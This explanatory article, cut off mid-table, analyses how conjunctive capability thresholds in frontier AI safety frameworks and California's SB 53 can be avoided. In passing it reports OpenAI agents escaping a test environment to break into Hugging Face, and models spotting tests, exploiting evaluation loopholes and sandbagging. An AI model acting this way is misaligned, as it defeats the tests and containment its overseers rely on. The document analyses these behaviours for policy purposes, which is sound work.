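# Conjunctive capability thresholds in AI safety commitments and how they are avoided

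## What is a conjunctive capability threshold?

Companies that build the most advanced AI models publish policies, usually called safety frameworks, that name dangerous abilities a model might acquire and promise stronger safeguards if one appears. The stated level of ability is called a capability threshold. Common examples are helping an amateur make a biological weapon and breaking into well-defended computer networks without human help. A capability threshold is conjunctive when several conditions must all be met before the promise applies. For example, the model might have to help a certain kind of person do a certain kind of harm, and help more than older tools would. If any condition is not met, the promise does not apply, however dangerous the model may be in other respects.

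### If-then commitments

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the promise behind a threshold roughly as follows: if a model has capability X, then risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if it needs time to install them.

In the primer's worked example, the "if" is a model that can coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The "then" has two requirements. The developer may release the model only in ways that would reliably prevent a determined person from getting such advice from it. The developer must also store the model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which let anyone who has them run or alter the model) where terrorists would be very unlikely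 to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet both requirements should not release the model or even keep it.

Nobody can directly test whether a model would enable people to build a weapon. The decisive experiment would give reasonably talented people without deep expertise some basic equipment, the model and an instruction to build one, then compare their success with that of a group working without the model. Developers instead use proxy evaluations. Some are laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute organism, but far more are biology and chemistry questions, which are easier than building a weapon. A model that does badly on these questions probably couldn't help much with a weapon, but a good score is much weaker evidence that it could. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace therefore describes leaving a buffer, so that safeguards take effect when tests suggest the dangerous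 capability is near, rather than once it is plainly there.

If-then commitments appeal partly because people can support them without agreeing on when the danger will arrive. Someone who thinks it will come next year can expect safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it will never come has agreed to little more than running tests.

### From voluntary policy to legal duty

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed voluntary commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a framework with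 thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

Four more companies signed later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve frameworks published by December 2025, nine of which contained capability thresholds. It also lists six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had published none.

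The Seoul text left companies free to define thresholds by other means, such as estimates of risk. Most chose capability, and *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains the choice as a compromise. The computing power used in training is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of danger, since a small model can be harmful and a large one benign. The probability and scale of harm would be the most direct measure, but nobody can yet estimate them reliably for AI. Capability falls between the two, though the Forum concedes that it is still an indirect proxy for risk, because the harm a model does also depends on who uses it and how.

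California then made part of this practice law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). It was the first state statute specifically on frontier AI safety, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The Act requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, which only the state's Attorney General can sue to recover. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

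SB 53 leaves the thresholds to each large developer, which must describe how it defines and assesses them and then follow that description. The wording of a company document therefore now has legal consequences that its drafters may not have had in mind. The company can still change the wording, but it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of a material change. Such changes are frequent. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026.

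Courts may soon have to judge how well companies keep their promises. In November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which the company's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges, among other things, that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Its caption cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance statutes. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026: *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

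### And, or, unless

A duty's trigger is the full set of conditions that must hold before the duty applies. A capability threshold may be only one part of the trigger. How the conditions combine matters as much as what they are. Suppose a town makes a rule about muzzling dogs.

- **Conjunctive trigger.** Owners must muzzle a dog if it is large *and* has bitten someone *and* is off the lead. A large dog with a record of biting can go without a muzzle as long as it stays on the lead.
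- **Disjunctive trigger.** Owners must muzzle a dog if it is large *or* has bitten someone *or* is off the lead. Any one of these is enough.
- **Conjunctive exemption.** Owners must muzzle every dog *unless* it is small *and* has never bitten anyone *and* is on the lead.

The exemption uses "and" throughout, but it has the same effect as the disjunctive trigger, which requires a muzzle on any dog that is large, has bitten, or is off the lead. Adding a condition to a conjunctive trigger means fewer dogs must wear a muzzle, while adding one to a conjunctive exemption means more must. So a reader can't tell whether "and" makes a rule stricter or looser without knowing whether it is in the duty or in the exception.

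SB 53 has both a conjunctive trigger and a conjunctive exemption. A developer must publish and follow a framework only if it has both trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The Act also bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with a framework, but it exempts a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances.

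OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the clearest case of a capability threshold that uses "or". It sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before release at High, and during development as well at Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. A model that can't run a complete attack can therefore still qualify by the second route.

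However, each route itself combines several conditions, so the threshold is an "or" between two sets of "and" conditions. On a plain reading, a model that is very good at discovering flaws but poor at exploiting them satisfies neither route. The word "automating" adds another condition. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic called the High threshold vague and pointed out that AI might massively boost human hackers well before it automates their work. OpenAI also introduces the two routes with the word "including", so a reader could take them as examples and count other ways of removing bottlenecks as well.

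OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It was still applying the framework's thresholds on 1 September, when it placed a model at Critical for the first time (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*).

### Conditions without an "and"

Many conditions in these thresholds are not joined by a conjunction. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons, for example, states its requirements in a single sentence with no "and" between them. A model reaches the threshold if it gives "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help that enables them to create known threats. The help counts only to the extent that it exceeds what the tools of 2021 could provide.

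The kind of user is one such condition. A model that helped only trained experts to reproduce a known pathogen would miss OpenAI's High threshold, which covers help to novices. It would also miss the Critical threshold, which requires a model to either help experts develop novel threats or complete the whole process without human intervention. This gap exists only because of the kind of user OpenAI chose to specify. One defence of it is that experts can already do much of the work, so the model may add little.

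The year 2021 in the definition is a baseline condition, which compares the model with something else, in this case the tools of 2021. OpenAI's choice of baseline is fairly demanding because it disregards similar help that other chatbots now offer. The same model could look harmless if it were compared with rivals' current models.

Severity also helps determine which dangers get a threshold at all. OpenAI sets thresholds and prepares safeguards only for risks that meet all five of its criteria: plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's statutory threshold for catastrophic risk is far lower, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A danger could therefore be catastrophic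 under the statute but not severe by OpenAI's definition.

Tests add further conditions, because a company can act only on a capability that its tests reveal. OpenAI's category covers biological and chemical weapons, but the company prioritizes biological evaluations and treats the results as indicators for the whole category. A model that was unusually capable in chemistry would be judged to reach the threshold only if the biological tests detected that capability or someone investigated further.

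In practice, people inside OpenAI decide when the promise takes effect. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, approves the accounts of possible harm behind the thresholds and recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can accept or reject those recommendations, and a committee of its board oversees the decisions.

A condition can appear outside the threshold itself, in another column of the same table. OpenAI's description of the risk, next to its High cybersecurity threshold, says the danger arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, its term for a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for a severe attack, without human direction. A dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex model was mainly about whether those words limit the duty.

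### Purposes and lists

Older fields of regulation, especially arms control, have defined what a rule covers in two ways. A purpose-based definition covers anything made or held for a forbidden purpose. Arms-control specialists call this the general purpose criterion, and the treaty banning chemical weapons relies on it. A list-based definition covers only named items or items that meet stated technical specifications. SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations is list-based. Anyone with the training records can check whether a model meets it, but it excludes dangerous models trained with fewer operations.

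### What critics mean by gaming

When a company releases a powerful model without the safeguards it promised, critics often say it has gamed its threshold, which can mean very different things. A more neutral word is avoidance, which means staying outside a rule's wording while keeping what the rule was meant to restrain.

Evasion is deliberate when a company knows that a rule is meant to cover its model and arranges for one of the conditions not to be met. SB 53's drafters evidently anticipated this. The law counts a developer's revenue together with that of its affiliates, and it adds the computing power used for later fine-tuning to that used for the original training run, so a firm gains nothing by splitting itself in two or training its model in stages.

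In self-serving interpretation, a company adopts the least burdensome reading of ambiguous wording, perhaps quite sincerely, without having to rearrange any facts. Terms such as "meaningful" assistance and "reasonably hardened" targets make this easy, and an outsider who disagrees may have no better claim to the correct reading than the company has.

When measurement is weak, tests miss a capability the model has, and the company may be as mistaken as everyone else. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that reliable testing before release had become harder. Models more often distinguish a test from real use, and they exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

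These cases look alike from outside, and the boundaries between them can blur. A company that knows its tests are weak and prefers not to improve them is somewhere between bad measurement and evasion. The difference also matters in law. Under SB 53's exemption for statements, a developer would not be penalized for telling the public that its model was below the threshold if it had honestly and reasonably trusted a faulty test. The exemption would not cover a developer that hid what it knew, because it would not have acted in good faith, or one that sincerely held an untenable reading of its own framework, because its belief would not have been reasonable. The exemption applies only to statements, and the text in AGORA includes no good-faith exception to the penalty for failing to comply with the framework itself.

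## Why is a trigger with several conditions easier to avoid?

A trigger with several conditions applies only when all of them are met, so a company can avoid it by making any one of them false. Similarly, if a rule requires muzzles for large dogs that bite and are off the lead, an owner can avoid the muzzle by using a lead. The company has an incentive to choose the condition that is least burdensome to change.

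### The cheapest way out

Computer-security specialists have a standard way of doing this arithmetic. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) maps the possible attacks on a system as a branching diagram, with a safe as one example. A thief can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it can be opened later. Any one of these is enough, so opening the safe costs only as much as the cheapest method. Some methods need several steps, and the costs of those steps add up. For example, to overhear the combination, the thief must both listen in on the owner and get the owner to say it.

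A company can avoid a duty that applies when A, B and C all hold by making any one of them false, but to avoid a duty that applies when at least one holds, it must make all three false. Suppose the company would have to spend 5 to make A false, 20 to make B false and 50 to make C false. Avoiding the "A and B and C" trigger would cost 5, while avoiding the "A or B or C" trigger would cost 75, fifteen times as much.

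The burden of avoiding a condition could be measured in money, months of delay, sales lost by weakening a model, or embarrassment over a strained reading of the commitment. The strained reading may well be the easiest option, since it leaves the model unchanged.

Adding a fourth condition to the conjunctive trigger never makes the trigger more expensive to avoid, and makes it cheaper to avoid if the new condition costs less than 5 to defeat. Strengthening the cheapest condition raises the cost of avoidance only up to the cost of defeating the next cheapest. If a regulator rewrites A so that defeating it costs 100, the company defeats B instead, and the cost of avoidance rises from 5 to 20. The same is true of Schneier's safe. The cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. Paying that person more might raise the bribe needed to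 $80,000, but the cost of the attack would rise only to $60,000, because the thieves would switch to threats.

The figure of 75 is based on defeating each of the three conditions separately, but sometimes one step defeats several. Keeping a model inside the company, for instance, might defeat every condition that mentions release. Even so, avoiding the "or" version always takes at least as much effort as avoiding the "and" version, because anyone who has defeated all three conditions has also defeated the easiest one, which is enough to avoid the "and" version.

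A company can avoid the duty without bad intent. If the drafters chose a condition that has little to do with the danger, that condition may be unmet from the start, and the company then avoids the duty without trying to.

### What imperfect tests do

Companies use tests to check most conditions, and these tests can give false negatives and false positives. Doctors have the same problem when they combine several tests for a disease. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) gives formulas for the main ways of combining results. Suppose that each of three tests detects its condition 90% of the time when the condition is present and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when it is absent, and that the tests err independently.

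If all three tests must be positive, they detect a dangerous model 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of the time, and the false alarm rate is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.01%. If one positive is enough, the tests miss a dangerous model only when all three miss it, so detection rises to 99.9%, but 14.3% of safe models set off an alarm. A two-of-three rule falls between the two. The table applies each rule to 1,000 models, of which 10 are dangerous.

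| Rule | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Dangerous models missed | Safe models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 72.9% | 0.01% | 2.7 | 0.1 |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 0.7% | 0.3 | 7.2 |
| Any one | 99.9% | 14.3% | 0.01 | 141 |

The two-of-three rule beats a single test on both counts. Engineers use it for sensors that shut down industrial plants. *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018), a guide by the consultancy Kenexis, says the choice between such rules depends on how much safety the plant needs and on the frequency and cost of needless shutdowns.

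Moving from "all three" to "two of three" catches 2.4 more dangerous models and flags 7 more safe ones, or about three false alarms for each extra catch. Moving on to "any one" adds roughly 500 false alarms for each extra catch. On these figures, "all three" is the best rule only if missing a dangerous model is less than about three times as bad as putting needless safeguards on a safe one, which is hard to believe of thresholds written to prevent catastrophes. "Any one" is best only if a miss is at least roughly 500 times as bad, which is much easier to dispute.

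Detection gets worse as conditions are added. If independent tests each have a 90% detection rate and all must be positive, the combined rate is 59% for five tests and 35% for ten. The US FDA's guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) considers a drug that must show two separate benefits in a trial with an 80% chance of detecting each. If the two are independent, the chance of detecting both is only 64%. The guidance suggests enlarging the trial until the chance for each is about 90%, and it advises caution about requiring more than two benefits unless they are clinically very important. By the same arithmetic, three tests that must all be positive need a detection rate of about 96.5% each to reach 90% together.

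The false-alarm figure of 0.01% is also optimistic, because it assumes that all three conditions are absent. *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger, 1980) analysed a buyer who accepts upholstery fabric only if it passes separate tests of qualities such as strength, colourfastness and fire resistance, a procedure now called an intersection-union test. The buyer is most likely to accept bad fabric when it just misses one standard and easily meets the rest, and the risk is then the error rate of that one test. In the example above, a model that meets two conditions and lacks the third would set off a false alarm about 4% of the time, more than 300 times the rate when all three are absent. Still, if each test wrongly passes bad fabric at most 5% of the time, so does the whole procedure, even if the tests are correlated.

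Requiring every test to be positive protects whoever would suffer from a false positive. This is the buyer in the fabric example, where a positive result means that the product is good. When a positive result means that a model is dangerous, as it does for a capability threshold, the same rule protects the developer from needless safeguards but exposes the public to more dangers that the tests miss.

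Tests of the same AI model are unlikely to err independently. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes how correlation between tests changes the results. When tests tend to miss the same cases, "and" detects more than it would if the tests were independent, and "or" detects less. When their false alarms tend to coincide, "and" produces more of them and "or" fewer. Three tests that always agree amount to one test, so every rule gives 90% detection and 5% false alarms. If no two tests ever miss the same model, "and" detects only 70% and "or" detects everything. Correlation can therefore raise detection under "and", but never above that of the worst test alone. "Two of three" can also do worse than a single test, detecting only 85% under the least favourable correlation.

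Shared blind spots are a particular worry with AI. If a model detects that it is being tested and performs below its ability, every test may miss the same capability, and even a trigger that needs only one positive test will not be met. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. A report for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission explains that designers of older analogue reactor protection systems could usually assume that such failures would come only from slow processes like corrosion. That assumption no longer held once the systems contained software. Three sets of similar questions may give a company much less protection than three independent sets would.

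### Parts of a danger and evidence of a danger

Requiring all the conditions generally makes sense when the danger cannot exist without every one of them. It makes less sense when the conditions are only evidence of a danger, which may exist even if some of the evidence is missing.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) treats a cyberattack as a chain of phases and multiplies together the probabilities that each phase succeeds, given that the earlier ones did. An attacker who cannot get through a required phase fails. A phase may offer alternatives, such as getting into a network by phishing or by exploiting a software flaw. If those work independently 30% and 20% of the time, the chance of getting in is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44%. An accurate account of an attack therefore joins the required phases with "and" and the alternatives within a phase with "or",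 and a threshold with the same structure uses "and" correctly.

Requiring several positive tests makes it easier to miss a real case, as medical testing shows. Böttcher and colleagues consider three commercial antigen tests for COVID-19, which detected 74.8%, 68.1% and 68.7% of infections in people with symptoms. If the tests' errors were independent, a doctor who waited for three positive results would find about 35% of infected patients. A doctor who acted on any one positive would find over 97%, with false alarms in about 1.3% of healthy people, because each test rarely gives a false positive. Just as an infected patient can test negative on one test, a model that is a capable hacker may do badly on one of several tests of hacking skill. This is the problem with OpenAI's requirement that a model pass three cyber tests together.

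A condition is part of the danger if the danger would go away were the condition truly absent, and not just missed by the tests. If the danger would remain, the condition is only evidence of it. The FDA makes a comparable judgement about diseases. It may consider a migraine drug effective only if it relieves both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. For a burn treatment, either faster healing or less scarring could be enough. Rheumatoid arthritis trials sometimes combine the two approaches, requiring a patient to improve in two particular respects and in at least three of five others. The choice in each case depends on what matters about the disease.

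Even when an attack needs every condition in the trigger, the model may not have to supply them all, because a human attacker can carry out the one phase that the model can't. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm as the number of attempted attacks, times the probability that an attack succeeds, times the damage each success does. All three factors must be above zero for there to be any harm, but with human criminals at work they already are. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 10% succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year. A model that let the same criminals make 3,000 attempts, without making them any more skilful, would raise it to $300 million. A threshold that required the model to increase both the number of attacks and their success rate would not apply, even though the harm had tripled.

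Success in one phase of an attack is also correlated with success in the others, because each depends on the attacker's skill. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not account for correlation between stages. If half of all attackers are experts who get through each of three phases 90% of the time, and half are amateurs who do so 10% of the time, the average success rate for a single phase is 50%. An evaluator who measured each phase separately and multiplied the averages would put the chance of completing the attack at 12.5%. That is about a third of the true figure of about 36.5%, nearly all of which comes from the experts.

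### When "and" widens a rule

As in the muzzling example, joining conditions with "and" in an exemption makes the duty harder to avoid. Suppose a company must apply strong safeguards *unless* its model gives novices no meaningful help, can't automate an attack and is available only to vetted users. If meeting these conditions costs 5, 20 and 50, the company must spend 75 to avoid the duty, and a fourth condition can only raise that total. Some weapons treaties contain exemptions of this kind.

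The error rates reverse as well. Suppose the company gets the exemption only if three independent tests all indicate that the model is safe. If each test wrongly clears a dangerous model 10% of the time, all three do so only 0.1% of the time. If each correctly clears a safe model 95% of the time, all three do so 85.7% of the time, so 14.3% of safe models keep safeguards they don't need. These match the figures for "any one" in the table. Berger's fabric buyer follows the same rule, rejecting anything that hasn't passed every test. If the exemption's conditions are instead joined by "or", the company only has to meet the easiest condition.

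The two wordings can still differ in practice when the evidence is incomplete. Under a trigger, someone has to establish that the conditions hold before the company must act, so missing evidence favours the company. Under an exemption, the company has to establish that it qualifies, so missing evidence leaves the duty in place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 several developers reported early-warning alerts or could not rule out that further evaluation would show that a new model had crossed a threshold. Where a developer could not rule this out, a trigger that required proof would not yet have applied to the model, but a duty with an exemption that required proof of safety would have.

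### The case for requiring several conditions

One good reason to make a trigger narrow is that capability is only an indirect proxy for risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that companies may set overly restrictive thresholds if they consider only whether a capability *could* cause a catastrophe and ignore how likely that is. Conditions about the user, the target or the amount of help are ways to account for that likelihood.

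Precision matters most when real danger is rare. In the table, the "any one" rule flags 151 models, of which only 10 are dangerous. Staff who investigated them all would find nothing in 14 cases out of 15, and might reasonably start to treat alarms as a formality. The "all three" rule flags about seven models, and nearly every one is dangerous. Longer lists of alternatives are worse. If any one of twenty independent conditions were enough, and each had a 5% false-alarm rate, 64% of safe models would set off the trigger, so it would hardly distinguish them from dangerous ones.

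Needless safeguards delay useful products, keep legitimate researchers from tools they need, and occupy people who should be working on the models that are dangerous. Anterola and colleagues warn that when one company adopts weaker trigger conditions, its rivals are under pressure to match it. If a company keeps having to respond to false alarms and its competitors don't, it has a strong reason to rewrite its policy. A narrow promise that the company keeps could then protect the public better than a broad one that it soon abandons.

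These arguments are strong, but they depend on the danger being rare and on nobody trying to avoid the trigger. Böttcher and colleagues find that "and" suits rare diseases, for which false positives are the main source of error, and that "or" suits common ones. As AI improves, dangerous capabilities should become more common among new models. If 500 of the 1,000 models in the table were dangerous, the "all three" rule would miss about 136 of them, while "any one" would flag about 71 safe ones. The error rates also apply only to honest tests of conditions that nobody has tampered with. A company that wants to avoid the trigger can target the weakest condition, which makes its chance of escaping much greater than random error alone would make it.

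A rule can gain some precision without using "and". More accurate tests reduce false alarms under any rule, and so does requiring two positive results out of three. Averaging the scores is another option, which lets a very strong result on one test make up for a weak one on another. McBee, Peters and Waterman (2014), in *Combining Scores in Multiple-Criteria Assessment Systems*, compared "and", "or" and averaging as ways of selecting gifted pupils, which also involves using several imperfect tests to measure one underlying ability.

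### Rules, standards and cut-offs

Lawyers distinguish between rules, which fix in advance what is allowed, and standards, which leave someone to judge each case. A speed limit is a rule, while a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard. Safety regulation uses both. Koessler and colleagues cite a US aviation rule that failures preventing continued safe flight should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. They also describe the British standard that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which typically means reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Many industries combine the two by treating risk above a numerical limit as unacceptable and applying the standard to a range below it.

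A rule is easier for outsiders to check, but it also lets a company see exactly where to stop. It is harder to stay just below a standard, but under a voluntary framework the company itself usually interprets the standard. This discretion does not always favour the regulated firm, since critics of the British standard call it vague and say that it can encourage excessive caution. Koessler and colleagues see the trade-off in numerical limits on risk. Fixing the limit in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable, but may tempt it to produce an artificially low estimate. Conjunctive thresholds often mix rules and standards, so a company may be able to choose between arranging the facts so that a precise condition is not met and arguing that a vague one is not.

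Tax records are good evidence that people adjust to cut-offs. *Frictions and taxpayer responses* (2020) examined 40 years of British income tax and social security thresholds. Owner-managers of companies and the self-employed clustered at the points where tax rates rose, while people whose only income was from employment did not. Most employees seem to have had little room to adjust. Where crossing a threshold raised tax on their whole income, fewer than a quarter of employees clustered, even where doing so would have given them more to spend and more free time.

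Weak checking can have a similar effect. Garbinti, Goupille-Lebret and colleagues (*Tax Design, Information, and Elasticities*, 2024) studied a French reform that required people below a certain level of wealth to report less information. Reported wealth fell sharply, and its annual growth averaged 20% lower among affected taxpayers. They attribute the decline to evasion that the lighter reporting made easier.

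AI developers are more like the owner-managers than the employees. They decide what to train, which tests to run and when, and how to describe the results, and outsiders can check little of this. The comparison is imperfect because a taxpayer near a threshold knows exactly how much money is at stake, while a developer may not know how close its model is to a vaguely worded capability. There are also too few frontier developers, with thresholds too different from one another, to look for the same statistical clustering. Clustering alone would not establish a motive anyway. A self-employed person whose income stops just short of a higher tax rate may have decided to work less, though the French economists had evidence pointing to evasion.

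## Which conditions do AI policies and laws combine?

Companies often revise their frameworks, so any account of the wording needs a date. Anthropic's framework is version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December. OpenAI's is version 2, from April 2025. OpenAI was rewriting it in August, but its *Safety* news page lists no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November, so version 2 was probably still in force.

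### OpenAI's biological threshold

OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons combines five conditions in one sentence. The model's help must be meaningful, exceed what unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 would give, go to novices, and enable them to create a threat, and that threat must be known.

OpenAI does not quantify "meaningful", so the company has to decide how much help is enough. The 2021 date makes the condition about older tools easier to meet, but the words "unlimited access" make it harder, because the comparison assumes a novice with every tool available in 2021 and unlimited time to use them, which few real novices had.

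"Enables them to create" may be the hardest of the five conditions. A model that raised a novice's chance of success from 1% to 5% would make attacks more likely, but readers could disagree about whether it "enables" the novice. The wording also covers only creation, while OpenAI's tests cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent. On a literal reading, a model that helped a lot with release but little with the earlier stages would do well on the release questions and still not meet the threshold.

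The other two conditions come from OpenAI's account of the danger. OpenAI uses High for capabilities that significantly increase an existing risk, here terrorism by non-state groups using known agents, and Critical for capabilities that open up a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". High therefore pairs novices with known threats, while Critical pairs experts with novel ones. The reasoning is sensible enough, because untrained attackers lack skill and a model that supplies it removes that obstacle. But the pairing means that neither level covers experts working on known threats.

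OpenAI makes its trigger slightly less strict by promising to start work on safeguards if a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before the company has made a formal decision. This is a weaker commitment than a promise to withhold the model.

### Which dangers get a threshold

A risk must also meet all five of OpenAI's criteria before OpenAI gives it a threshold. Two of them are narrower than their names suggest. "Measurable" means that OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. "Net new" means that the same kind of attacker could not bring about the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, using existing tools without frontier AI.

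In version 2, OpenAI removed nuclear weapons from the tracked categories despite their severity. It says that it can't fully study the danger outside a classified setting, because much of the necessary expertise is classified, and that physical barriers such as access to fissile material are high. It also removed persuasion, because it concluded that the risks did not fit the criteria. Two kinds of autonomy, including a model's ability to survive and copy itself without help, became "research categories" because OpenAI thought its accounts of the harm were not mature enough. For research categories, it promises further study and, in some cases, particular precautions.

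By the test in the previous section, measurability is not part of the danger, because a nuclear risk that nobody can measure still exists. The practical reason for the criterion is that a company cannot keep a promise to act at a capability level it cannot detect. But a danger may be hard to measure for reasons unrelated to its severity, such as secrecy.

Some research categories also combine conditions. OpenAI defines sandbagging as the "ability and propensity" to perform differently in tests than in real use, so a model that could sandbag but showed no inclination to would not count.

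### Meta and Google DeepMind

OpenAI says that Meta's Frontier AI Framework partly inspired the five criteria. The framework's February 2025 version used an even more demanding comparison. Meta would stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario that Meta had identified as potentially catastrophic, and Meta could not mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. A model that gave significant help towards such a scenario without enabling it reached only the level below, at which Meta would withhold release.

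Read literally, "uniquely" means that a model doesn't meet the threshold if another tool would also be sufficient. If two companies each finish a model that can guide a novice through an attack, neither model uniquely enables it. The argument for the word is that restricting one model achieves little when the same harm is possible without it, which matters particularly to a company that has released many of its models for anyone to download. But it would be odd for a safety rule to relax because a second dangerous model exists.

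Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its framework, a model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help, in one of the company's reference scenarios, to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. The kind of attacker, the scenario and the scale of harm are all conditions. Using "additional expected harm" improves on a test of capability alone because it accounts for the number of attempts as well as their chance of success. But the company has to estimate expected harm, which nobody can yet do reliably for AI.

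### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, "create/obtain and deploy" weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Help with obtaining a weapon counts, which OpenAI's wording leaves out, but the model must also be able to help deploy it. This threshold has no baseline year.

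The second threshold concerns novel weapons, and Anthropic revised it in May 2026 to track the danger more closely. A model crosses it by enabling a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programmes, to design and deploy a new agent from start to finish. With only the best AI models of 2023, the team would have had to recruit one of the few hundred or so leading specialists in the world. The weapon must also be capable of causing an event about as bad as COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic chose these conditions because it sees scarce expertise as the main barrier to such weapons at present, so a model becomes dangerous when it can replace the expert.

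The severity condition probably excludes most chemical weapons from the second threshold. Few could plausibly match a pandemic, because a chemical agent harms only the people it reaches and can't spread around the world by itself as a new pathogen can. The thresholds also leave a gap like OpenAI's, since a trained team that wanted help with a known agent fits neither description well.

These gaps matter less than they would at OpenAI, because Anthropic already applies the relevant safeguards. These include filters that block dangerous conversations, controls on who may bypass the filters, and security measures to prevent theft of the model. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the safeguards for the first threshold and extend them to more uses for the second.

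Much more depends on Anthropic's threshold for automated research and development (R&D), which has two routes. On one, Anthropic's models could replace its entire staff of research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. On the other, AI progress has accelerated dramatically, for reasons likely to involve automation. The second route has several conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI.
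- The rate is also double the fastest sustained rate, over at least three generations of models, that Anthropic has seen without such help.
- Automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Suppose that capabilities improved by at most 10 points a year in the past, that progress would have slowed to 4 points a year without AI's help, and that with AI's help it is 9. AI has more than doubled the pace, but 9 is less than 20, which is twice the past peak, so the second condition fails. Anthropic revised the definition in July 2026 partly to settle cases like this. It explained that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that if AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, the trend may simply continue.

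Even when a condition is numerical, people can disagree about whether it has been met. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR used the private version of Anthropic's report to calculate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not yet crossed the threshold.

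The table lists the main company thresholds. Where a threshold can be met by more than one route, the middle column gives the conditions for the routes shown.

| Threshold | Joined by "and" | Joined by "or" |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | Meaningful help; beyond the tools of 2021; to novices; enables creation; known threat | Biological or chemical |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | Route 1: helps an expert; novel threat; highly dangerous. Route 2: full production cycle; no human intervention | Route 1 or route 2 |
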